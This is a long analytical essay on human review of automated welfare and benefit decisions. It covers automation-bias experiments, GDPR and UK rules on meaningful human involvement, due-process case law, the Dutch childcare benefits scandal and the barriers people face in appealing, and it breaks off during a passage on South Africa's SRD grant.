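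The participants in the first two experiments were ordinary citizens, and they followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, found neither this tendency nor a preference for the algorithm over the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the scandal's effect may fade.

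The finding of no automation bias shows only that people trusted the algorithm no more than they trusted a human expert. They may have trusted both too much.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers using a realistic mock system for predictive policing followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. An officer with sound judgement can therefore correct a bad proposal, but a prejudiced officer will tend to approve proposals that fit the prejudice. Reviewers are especially likely to approve a wrong fraud score when it concerns someone from a group they distrust. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports frequent overrides and a pattern of longer sentences for Black convicts, which suggests that prejudice may also explain some overrides.

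### How often people accept a wrong proposal

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked people to identify aircraft using a printed guide and an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials (143 of 1,592), and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. These seem to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so the rate among trials with wrong advice would be higher.

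In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common than following incorrect advice. This matters a lot when most proposals are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. An official corrects 20 of them but also wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 correct ones, which is 19. The agency has then paid for 1,000 reviews and reduced its wrong decisions from 50 to 49.

AI suggestions can also lead experts to abandon correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, recording their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments.

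Much of the older evidence of automation bias comes from people with little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks that resembled their real work found much weaker evidence of bias or none.

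That is encouraging for trained officials, but their working conditions may cancel the advantage. In *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a University of Michigan news item, Green says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An official who must approve 200 drafts a day may behave more like an online worker paid by the task than like a pathologist. Rare errors are also harder to spot, because an official who has just seen 49 correct proposals in a row has little reason to look closely at the fiftieth.

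Language models may make matters worse because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues. There is little direct evidence from benefits offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots could help caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. But an agency also needs to know how many wrong drafts its caseworkers would sign. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of review in the main US food benefit, assumed that staff would correct 80% of the real errors that an AI flagged, and also tested 60% and 100%.

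There is even less evidence on agents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. An official who reads an agent's draft would have to notice that the agent never asked the single parent for a payslip. This is an error of omission, but the aircraft experiment measured only errors of commission.

### What helps a reviewer find the error

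*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The official then has to look at the evidence before the proposal. The pathology experiment shows that this only partly solves the problem, since its experts had also decided first. Deciding first also works badly when the evidence itself is misleading, because an official who adds up the payroll report herself may also arrive at the wrong figure of 800.

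Pointing reviewers to the relevant evidence has given better results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied checks on debt claims that a court may grant because the defendant has not replied. Reviewers decided whether the papers met each legal requirement, and an AI tool cited the relevant passages. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by more than 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. These figures measure reviewers' overall accuracy, not how often they noticed a bad citation.

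Explanations have worked less well. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust, and *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that they can increase over-reliance. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. A reviewer can easily check a reference to page 4 of the tenancy agreement, but usually not a list of the model's most influential features.

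Giving reviewers more time may help less than expected. In the pathology experiment, the rate of wrong switches was about 7% with or without time pressure, though time pressure made the resulting errors larger. The reviewers of debt claims became both faster and more accurate because they knew where to look.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An agency should therefore make it as easy to reject a draft as to approve it. Nevada's plan to investigate every revised ruling would make rejecting a draft harder than approving it.

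*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that an override never harms anyone's career. Both ideas are sensible, but they are design principles rather than experimental results.

### When an approval counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions, such as refusing a social benefit, that are based "solely" on automated processing, unless a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies when an official approves every automated score.

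Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, a credit score can itself count as the automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, even if that company signs off on the final outcome. This suggests that a public agency should ask how far its outcome depends on the score, but "draws strongly" sets no threshold for how much dependence is too much.

Regulators enforce the article. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) announced a penalty for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has appealed. The regulator found these decisions fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on how much human checking would have been enough.

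Article 22 of the GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025, described in Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, and Rijo notes that the Commission has tried to change that reading. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing text remained in force.

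Britain has already rewritten its rule on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Huq explains that the person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

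An agency can avoid all four of these duties by having an official take a meaningful part in the decision. The claimant keeps her ordinary appeal, but she loses a separate right to human intervention because the decision was approved by an official who may have missed the error.

Simple software may fall outside the rules altogether. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* as draft guidance. It treats the automatic application of a simple rule as a decision by the person who set the rule, not by the system. On that reading, the formula that takes 50 off the single parent's award for every 100 she earns might not count as automated decision-making, but a benefit decision based on profiling would.

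The regulator expected to publish final guidance in summer 2026, with a statutory code to follow in 2027 at the earliest, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Ministers may also define "meaningful" in further legislation, as Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* points out.

### Evidence that an official really checked

The draft guidance says that the criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. It also tells organisations to keep a record of how the human took part. For the single parent's award, the evidence might look like this:

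| What the ICO's draft asks of the official | Evidence that would help to show it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| She reviewed the decision while it could still change | The log shows that she opened the payroll report before the letter went out | Her name at the foot of the letter |
| She had the discretion and authority to alter it | Written power to substitute another award, and past cases in which officials used it | A senior job title |
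| She understood the system's logic and limits | Training that covered late wages as a known problem | A general course on AI |
| She took the relevant data into account | A note on why the report shows two payments in May | A draft that cites the report |

The ICO has found that organisations often overestimate their own checks. Its *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, reports that most employers said their tools only supported decisions. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every candidate, but she read the applications that the tool had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though other candidates in the same process received a real review. A benefits office could easily give its refusals as little attention, so evidence about how it reviews cases on average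 would not settle a particular appeal.

Frequent agreement with the system is a warning sign that reviewers are missing errors, but it is not proof. An official who approves 99% of proposals may be working with a system that is right 99% of the time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the ICO's view at the time that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

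The agency could test which of the two explanations is right by adding 50 files with known mistakes to an official's ordinary work and removing them before any letter goes out. If she catches 20, her estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. The test errors must resemble real ones, because a misspelt name is much easier to find than a late wage payment. A high detection rate would not prove that she read the single parent's file, but a low one would undermine the agency's claim that its approvals protect people.

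### Does mandatory approval legitimise a bad system?

Green's second criticism is that a requirement for human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. The agency and its supplier can point to the official who reviewed the decision, and she takes the blame for errors she had little chance of finding. If an official had approved every Robodebt notice, she might have checked the division by 26, found it correct and signed. The scheme would have been just as unlawful, but harder to criticise for being fully automated.

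One argument for requiring human approval is that otherwise nobody looks at unusual cases before the decision takes effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out the usual argument that people judge such cases better and bring ethical considerations to them. *Man and machine* provides some evidence for this, reporting that a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm and that their decisions reflected additional information. Other judges did worse than the algorithm, so requiring someone to approve each case does not guarantee better judgment.

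Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This seems the better position because it keeps the official but doesn't count her as a safeguard until someone has tested whether she notices the AI's errors. However, it requires more work before a system starts, and a small agency may struggle to run a convincing test.

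An agency could also send reviewers fewer cases and give them more time for each. An official with 400 minutes a day for reviews can spend two minutes on each of 200 files or ten minutes on each of 40. But *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the software refers only the cases it scores as uncertain, the single parent's file may never reach a reviewer, because adding 400 and 400 doesn't look uncertain.

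### Why a reviewer on appeal may do better

An appeal brings a case to a reviewer because a person thinks the decision is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and 20 of the people affected by those errors appeal, along with 30 people whose decisions were right. The reviewer then sees errors in two of every five cases, compared with one in 20 for the first official, and so has far more reason to look for them.

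The appellant can also tell the reviewer where to look. If the appeal says "My April wages arrived in May, and here is the payslip", the reviewer can check two dates instead of searching the whole file. The experiments suggest this should help, since people resist a wrong answer better when it is easy to check and correct it more often when correcting it takes little effort. However, none of the experiments compared first approvers with appeal reviewers, so the appeal reviewers' advantage is an inference.

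The reviewer sees the system's proposal along with a colleague's approval, and may take the two as independent opinions when the colleague approved the proposal without checking it. She could guard against this by writing down her own finding on the disputed fact before she reads the original decision. She also needs the power to act on that finding, and European guidance quoted by the ICO requires a reviewer with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

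If the decision letter gave no reasons, though, the appellant may write only "I disagree", and the reviewer then has to search the file much as the first official did.

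## How far an appeal body may decide the case again

What a reviewer can do about a mistake she has found depends on the appeal body she works for. These bodies differ in how independent they are of the agency, whether they establish the facts themselves, how much weight they give to the agency's view and what they can order. They also differ in whether the agency must keep paying, or stop collecting, until they decide.

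Independence matters most when a claimant objects to something the agency does routinely. The official who reviews the single parent's award and the colleague who approved it may both work under an instruction to count wages in the month they arrive. A tribunal can ignore that instruction unless the law makes it binding.

Some reviewers can accept new evidence, such as her payslip, while others see only the agency's file. When the facts arose can also matter. Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a report by the highest Dutch administrative court on its own mistakes, explains that Dutch judges normally assess whether a decision was lawful when the agency made it, so they usually cannot consider later events.

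Deference is the weight a reviewer gives to the agency's view. Dutch judges form their own view of whether a fine is right, but they are more cautious about judging whether a site suits new housing, because that choice involves policy. A reviewer has little reason to defer to an agency about the month in which someone earned her wages. Officials who rely on a fraud score may understand it no better than the judge does, so its technical appearance may not justify deference.

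Some appeal bodies can set the award themselves, while others can only quash the decision and send it back to the same agency and its software.

### Who bears the loss during the wait

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped people's welfare payments after deciding that they no longer qualified. They could object in writing beforehand, but got a hearing only afterwards. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off might otherwise lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding could not have taken part in the original decision.

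Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would rarely recover money paid to people who turned out to be ineligible. He also expected the government to respond by investigating new applicants longer before paying them, which would hurt others in need.

Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited the ruling. George Eldridge received disability benefits, and officials told him that his medical reports no longer supported his claim. He replied in writing, and they stopped the payments. The court held by six votes to two that he was not entitled to a hearing beforehand. It weighed three factors:

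- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much a further safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

The court reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need and that medical reports were fairly reliable evidence. Eldridge could also have a full hearing later and recover any money he was owed. But the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year, and Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture.

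The same test applies to the single parent. Suppose the agent takes the 800 in the payroll report as her new monthly earnings and proposes to cut her award from 700 to 500 from June. An appeal takes three months, so she would go without 600 while she waited. Her benefit depends on need, as the benefit in *Goldberg* did, but she would keep most of it.

The risk of error depends on which decisions the court counts. *Mathews* looked at typical cases, not rare exceptions. Perhaps 3% of all monthly recalculations are wrong, but among cuts that follow two payments in one month, the figure might be 60%. The parties in *Mathews* had a similar disagreement, proposing error rates from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants had appealed to a hearing. For the single parent, the narrower group is fairer, because the agent could see the double payment. Asking her for a payslip would catch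 most of these mistakes, and an oral hearing would add little.

Asking the question costs the agency almost nothing, but continuing to pay her costs more. If 100 such people appeal and 60 are right, paying everyone the extra 200 a month for three months costs 60,000. The agency already owed 36,000 of that and may recover some of the remaining 24,000. On these invented figures, the three factors favour asking her before the cut and continuing to pay her until someone has considered her answer. They probably do not require an oral hearing first.

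### A benefit designed to run like a machine

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when people have a right of appeal but the appeal bodies do not use their powers, or do not believe they have them. Under the childcare allowance, which dates from 2005, the state pays most of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. The Benefits department of the tax authority checks claims and recovers overpayments. About 583,000 households were receiving the allowance by 2020.

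According to the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the law had a serious gap from the start. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills as well as acting as a court, recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the department to operate like a machine. Until 2011 the department's computer systems were also so poor that it sometimes checked claims five years after paying them. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they faced the largest debts.

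In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers demanded tougher action. The department received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup the money every year by reducing incorrect payments, which gave it a financial reason to find such payments.

That summer, the tax authority set up a team to pursue people who organised fraud through childcare businesses. In practice, the department stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used a suspected business, sometimes without warning and before investigating them individually. Senior officials discussed the "dilemma" of assuming, without supporting data, that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were not. In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the department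 still pursued its customers.

### What the risk model did

In 2013 the department introduced a machine-learning model to classify risk, and many accounts present the scandal as a failure of an algorithm. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. Engineers trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It then used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, to score each new application or change from 0 to 1.

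Each month, staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. The department also said that in principle staff checked every application scoring above 0.8. A high score could delay an applicant's payments and usually led to a request for documents. The official handling the file could not see which indicators had produced the score, so he could not have told the parent why the department had doubts about her.

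From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it was not enough for a high score, but combined with other indicators it made a manual check more likely. The model treated Dutch people with a second nationality as Dutch. However, the department kept records of their second nationality that it did not need, and it separately used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud.

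In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these three uses of nationality. It found all three unlawful, and the two that concerned risk selection and fraud also discriminatory. The minister accepted the findings. In July 2017, the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and the department's director corrected that statement only in April 2019. A parent who appealed between those dates could hardly have complained about an indicator that the tax authority had denied using.

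### Ten thousand euros for a missing hundred

The largest debts came from a rule unrelated to machine learning. If a parent could not prove that she had paid the full cost of childcare, the department set her allowance for the whole year at zero and demanded back everything it had paid her. It did the same for some administrative errors, such as a missing signature.

Suppose a parent received a €10,000 allowance and had to contribute €1,000 herself. She can prove that the nursery received the whole allowance and €900 of her own money. She has accounted for €10,900 out of €11,000, or 99%.

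| Method | What she must repay |
|---|---|
| All or nothing | €10,000 |
| Reclaim only the unpaid contribution, as tax officials proposed in 2014 | €100 |
| Reduce the allowance in proportion to the proven costs | About €91 |

The department normally demanded repayment in 24 equal instalments, in this case about €417 a month. Parents could ask for a plan that suited their means, but not if officials thought they had acted with malice or gross negligence. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests on that ground, often because a parent had reported late that her childcare had stopped. Parents who could not pay risked losing their cars or homes.

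The statute did not clearly require any of this. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had not paid her contribution. He thought a proportionate reduction was possible and advised the department to assess each case on its merits. He called the strict reading merely "arguable", but the department chose it and defended it in court.

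### Three levels of appeal

A parent could first file an objection with the department, then go to a district court, and finally to the judicial division of the Council of State. But decisions were unclear, the department handled objections slowly, and its reviewers were not independent of the first assessor.

She might need to do this many times. The department issued separate decisions for each year about advances, entitlement, repayment and payment plans, and any decision she didn't challenge normally counted as lawful. The administrative judges could decide whether she owed the money, but other courts dealt with how the department collected it. According to the district courts' own report of October 2021, which Raad van State quotes, judges in most of those courts could not see how collection affected families. Many of the judges did not know that the department often took money that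 the law protects for basic living costs.

The judges' files were not always complete either. Outside investigations found that the department had withheld some documents, which had not emerged in the appeals to the Council of State. Parents and their lawyers also complained that documents they had sent in were missing from the court file. Under the all-or-nothing rule, losing a single receipt for €100 could cost a parent €10,000. The judges let parents submit more information in some of the cases where they had complained of missing documents.

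The judges had the power to investigate facts themselves, and in their 2021 report they acknowledge that they should use it more when the two sides are so unequal. But more investigation would not have helped a parent who really could not prove the last €100. She needed the judges to reject the department's reading of the law, which they had followed since 2011.

### How the judges read the statute

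The judges first held that a parent who could not prove all her costs had no right to any allowance for the year. They then relied on section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, under which a parent owes the whole amount that the department reclaims. They took this to mean that the department had no power to reclaim less.

Dutch law also has a principle of proportionality, under which the harm a decision does to someone must not be disproportionate to its purpose. Parents relied on it, but the judges held that it could not apply where a specific statute left the department no choice. In a leading ruling of June 2016, they said the department could not consider the costs a parent had provably paid. The law professor Sjoerd Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the 2020 inquiry, concluded that the judges had applied no test of proportionality, not even a light one.

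These rulings also discouraged reform within the government. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, at first wanted parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. After the Council of State upheld full repayment on 19 December, his officials told him there was no other legal option. The department had asked the judges to approve its choice of full repayment, and ministers then treated the approval as proof that the law allowed nothing else.

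The judges allowed a few exceptions, such as for rounding differences. In March 2017 they also ruled that the department had acted unlawfully when it stopped a CAF 11 parent's allowance during the year. An internal memo that month recommended compensation, but nobody passed it to the responsible minister. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August, and officials treated the case as isolated.

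Legal scholar M.E. Gonzalez Perez argues that the rulings had left room for individual circumstances since 2013 and that the department failed to use it. Zijlstra disagrees because the main line of cases remained so strict. He also thinks it possible, though not probable, that the judges would have changed course earlier if the department had argued for a milder reading.

### The change of course in October 2019

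On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two rulings. One concerned a family that had to repay €34,566. The judges held that a parent who had paid part of her costs could be entitled to part of the allowance. They also held that section 26 made her liable to pay but did not require the department to collect the full amount. Both readings left the department some discretion, so the principle of proportionality applied.

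The department had defended the old rule as a deterrent. It argued that parents might overstate their costs and hope to avoid a check if they risked only a reduction to the right amount. The judges accepted that deterrence mattered, but not that it justified taking away the whole allowance from someone who had paid part of the costs. A fine for deliberate fraud could deter parents without punishing someone who had lost a receipt.

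The judges made the change by reinterpreting the law, without waiting for parliament to amend it. They cited the serious financial harm they had seen in many cases and reports on problem debt, including two from 2016 and 2017. Ministers had already decided two weeks earlier to work out a proportionate method. In their own report, the judges conclude that they could and should have changed course sooner, and they apologise to the parents. They still consider full repayment appropriate where a parent could account for nothing.

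Debt collection continued even after the rulings. In June 2019, ministers were already discussing compensation for the CAF 11 parents, but the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, let forced collection go on in similar cases. The department suspended it in early November, when parliament insisted.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that officials had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised around 40,000 victims among the almost 70,000 parents who had applied for compensation by the time registration closed at the end of 2023. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and many have claimed further damages. In 2025 the government aimed to finish compensating parents in 2027, some eight years after the Council of State changed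 course.

### The algorithm, the statute, the agency and the judges

| | What it contributed | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | More manual checks, with a higher chance of selection for foreign applicants | Why a missing €100 led to a debt of €10,000 |
| Statute | Large advances, a duty on parents to prove their costs, and no hardship clause | Why parents lost the whole allowance, which the text did not clearly require |
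| Benefits department | The strict reading, action against whole groups, refused payment plans and slow objections | Why the strict reading survived on appeal |
| Judges | Approval of the strict reading for eight years | Why the department suspected these families |

The model cannot have caused the all-or-nothing rule, because the department was considering the rule in 2009 and the judges accepted it in 2011, two years before the model existed. The fraud team also targeted parents because of the childcare business they used, and it did not need a risk score to do so. The 2020 inquiry did not examine risk profiles that used nationality, so we cannot tell from its findings how many victims the model selected.

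The model mainly affected who faced the checks, and the rule determined how much a small mistake cost them. If the department had chosen applications at random, the rule would still have ruined families, though foreign applicants would have faced fewer of the checks. If it had used the biased model with a proportionate rule, the parent in the example would have owed €91 instead of €10,000, though she would still have suffered discrimination and perhaps a delay in payment.

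The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second, broader inquiry, also blames all three branches of government. It adds that parliament passed poor laws and failed to fix them, and warns that the underlying patterns persist.

### What a wider review would need to cover

The parent with €900 in receipts needed a reviewer who would ask whether the statute required the department's rule and whether the result was out of proportion to her mistake. A right to a fresh decision on the facts would have helped her little, because nobody disputed the amount. The power to substitute a new decision would not have helped either if the reviewer had to apply the same rule.

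In Robodebt, tribunal members rejected the unlawful method, but the department ignored their decisions in other people's cases. In the Dutch parents' cases, the Dutch department did follow the rulings of the highest administrative court, but those rulings were wrong.

There is little sign that the Council of State's role as adviser to the government caused these rulings, although some critics blame the court's lack of independence. The Council's advisers had recommended the hardship clause that would have protected parents. Its judges had also shown that they could rule against the government in important cases, as they did over the AERIUS nitrogen software in 2017. Van Nispen and Omtzigt (2021) objected in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van de leden Van Nispen en Omtzigt*, that the Council both advises the government and judges its disputes with citizens. The 2024 inquiry recommended moving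 the judicial division into the ordinary judiciary, which would remove an appearance of bias.

Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the judicial division, called it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on points of law. His discomfort is understandable, because judicial independence should also protect judges from politicians. But the judges' own report later accepted the substance of the committee's criticism.

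### The case for a narrower review

Deciding every case again would be slow. Dutch public bodies make tens of millions of decisions a year, which the judges' report gives as one reason judges normally check an agency's decision rather than make their own. If a full rehearing takes six hours and a check of the reasons takes one, a tribunal with 600 hours can rehear 100 cases or check 600. If it chose full rehearings, the other 500 appellants would have to wait, perhaps without money.

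When appeal bodies decide cases again, their decisions may also be inconsistent, because two tribunal members can hear similar accounts and reach different results. A fixed reading of the law applies to everyone alike and gives officials a rule to follow. The Dutch judges gave uniformity and legal certainty as reasons for their strict interpretation. They also noted that critics have accused them of respecting legislation too little in the nitrogen cases and too much in the childcare cases.

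The objection about speed is a good reason to limit what a tribunal rehears. In the single parent's case, the tribunal could decide when she earned the second payment and leave the rest of the award alone. Continuing to pay claimants during an appeal would also make a delay less harmful to her, though those who lost would have more to repay.

Consistency is a weaker defence of the Dutch rule. A proportionate formula is just as uniform, because any two parents with the same receipts get the same result. The all-or-nothing rule was more uniform only in that it treated a parent who had proved 99% of her costs like one who had proved none. Consistency is a stronger concern for hardship exceptions, where the reviewer has to judge how much harm is too much. Published decisions can reduce the differences between reviewers, but some will remain.

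The judges now recommend deciding case by case until they have seen enough different cases to set a general line. They also recommend leaving room in that line for a fair result and revisiting it if it proves too harsh. This would make the law less predictable in the first few years of a new benefit. It also depends on suitable cases reaching the judges, and many parents' appeals failed before any judge considered their merits because the parents had missed a deadline or had not paid the court fee.

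## What people need to bring an appeal

Many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. When Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed most of them.

### How many people appeal

Disability benefit figures show at which stage people stop challenging a decision. In England and Wales, Personal Independence Payment helps with the extra costs of a long-term disability. Officials decide the claims, usually after a health professional's assessment, so the figures describe appeals in general, not appeals against software. A claimant who disagrees first asks for a mandatory reconsideration, an internal review by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions from 2021 to 2025 led to an appeal.

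Some of the other 66% had no reason to appeal, because the reconsideration had given them what they wanted. Over roughly the same period, the department changed the award in 28% of reconsiderations. If none of those people appealed, all the appeals came from the remaining 72%, of whom 47% appealed. If some of them did, that share is lower. The two percentages cover slightly different sets of cases, but they suggest that at least half of the people who gained nothing from internal review did not appeal.

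Some claimants who did appeal won without a hearing. In 19% of appeals against initial decisions, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the tribunal heard the case. It did so in 45% of appeals about reviews of existing awards.

The Scottish Government's *Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018*, a progress report for 2024–25, records 36,020 requests for internal review and 6,865 appeals, or about 19 appeals per 100 requests. The rate was 20 per 100 for the main adult disability benefit but only 6 per 100 for the Scottish Child Payment. These rates are approximate because some of the year's appeals followed requests from the year before. The child payment's rate may be lower because its rules are simpler and leave less to dispute, or because people think a smaller sum is not worth a tribunal hearing.

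### Why people with good cases stop

Some people do not recognise the error, like the Robodebt recipients who confirmed their annual income without knowing that the department would average it.

Others run out of time. A claimant with a month to appeal may spend three weeks waiting to see an adviser. Scotland is introducing a right to seek an internal review or appeal after more than a year if the circumstances are exceptional. This will help people who were in hospital, but probably not those who didn't understand the letter.

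Claimants can have good reason to fear the agency. They depend on the same officials for next month's money, and in some systems the body that reconsiders a case can lower the award as well as raise it. The agency could at least state in the decision letter whether an appeal can leave the claimant worse off.

People may also lack documents, as Robodebt recipients did when their former employers had closed, or be unable to find anyone to help them.

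Each of these obstacles stops some of the people who got past the one before. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions. If 60% of the people affected notice the error, 70% of those who notice act in time, and 60% of those who act in time can find the documents and help they need, 252 people bring a proper appeal. If the letter were clear enough for everyone to notice the error, that number would rise to 420, but 580 people would still not bring a proper appeal.

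### What people asked for in design studies

Researchers have mostly discussed contestability in theory, but a few have asked the people who would have to contest decisions. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, used a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. When someone reported an address, a machine-learning model would estimate the probability that the owner was letting it illegally. The city had not deployed the system, because the pandemic delayed data collection.

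The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes and knew varying amounts about AI. They asked each person to imagine that the system had flagged them, then asked what they would contest, how they would phrase it and what information they would need.

Participants wanted information that would help them understand and correct the decision, but they didn't expect information alone to be enough. They wanted to discuss the decision with officials and outside parties, such as legal advisers, and they looked for support from the agency and from other people in the same position. They also wanted to know who in the administration was responsible for what.

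People with a home to let are probably better off and more used to paperwork than most benefit claimants, and nobody in the study stood to lose anything. If even they wanted someone to talk to, a claimant with no income is likely to need that support more.

Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors, who help clients deal with welfare agencies, for *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*. They first studied what the counsellors needed to know and turned this into a list of requirements. They then designed and evaluated an interface for contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system, starting with rough versions and moving to detailed ones.

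The counsellors most wanted information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. They insisted that explanations be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel. A fraud flag can frighten an innocent person, and a counsellor may want to decide how to break the news. The explanations helped counsellors find grounds for a challenge and talk with clients, and a conversational format let them ask their own questions. Schmude and colleagues still found human intervention crucial. Their study examined what counsellors found useful and did not measure whether clients would win more appeals.

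*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), by Naveena Karusala and colleagues, is a qualitative study of how people with much less power seek land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They relied on intermediaries, such as charity workers and lawyers, to follow up applications and contest refusals. The researchers call this open-ended help "accompaniment", a term from global health. They argue that the system should do more to prevent wrong refusals, so that less depends on the applicant's persistence.

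Together, the studies suggest that people need different kinds of help depending on their case. The single parent whose April wages arrived in May needs information, because once she sees the two payment dates she can send a payslip. Someone who can't tell from the letter what the agency doubts needs to speak to an official. The carer who wants her nights at her father's house to count probably needs a representative, because she has to argue about what a statute means.

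### South Africa's grant for people without income

The Social Relief of Distress grant is a severe test of these ideas because the people who need it have the fewest means to appeal. South Africa introduced it in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with less than R624 a month of their own. About 8 million people were receiving it in November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

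The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants automatically. The press and some scholars discuss the case as one about AI, but the court judgment describes simple checks against records and a threshold, not machine learning.

| Automated check | What counts against the applicant | Who may be wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil status | A record that suggests income or other support | Someone who lost her job a year ago and is still on file |
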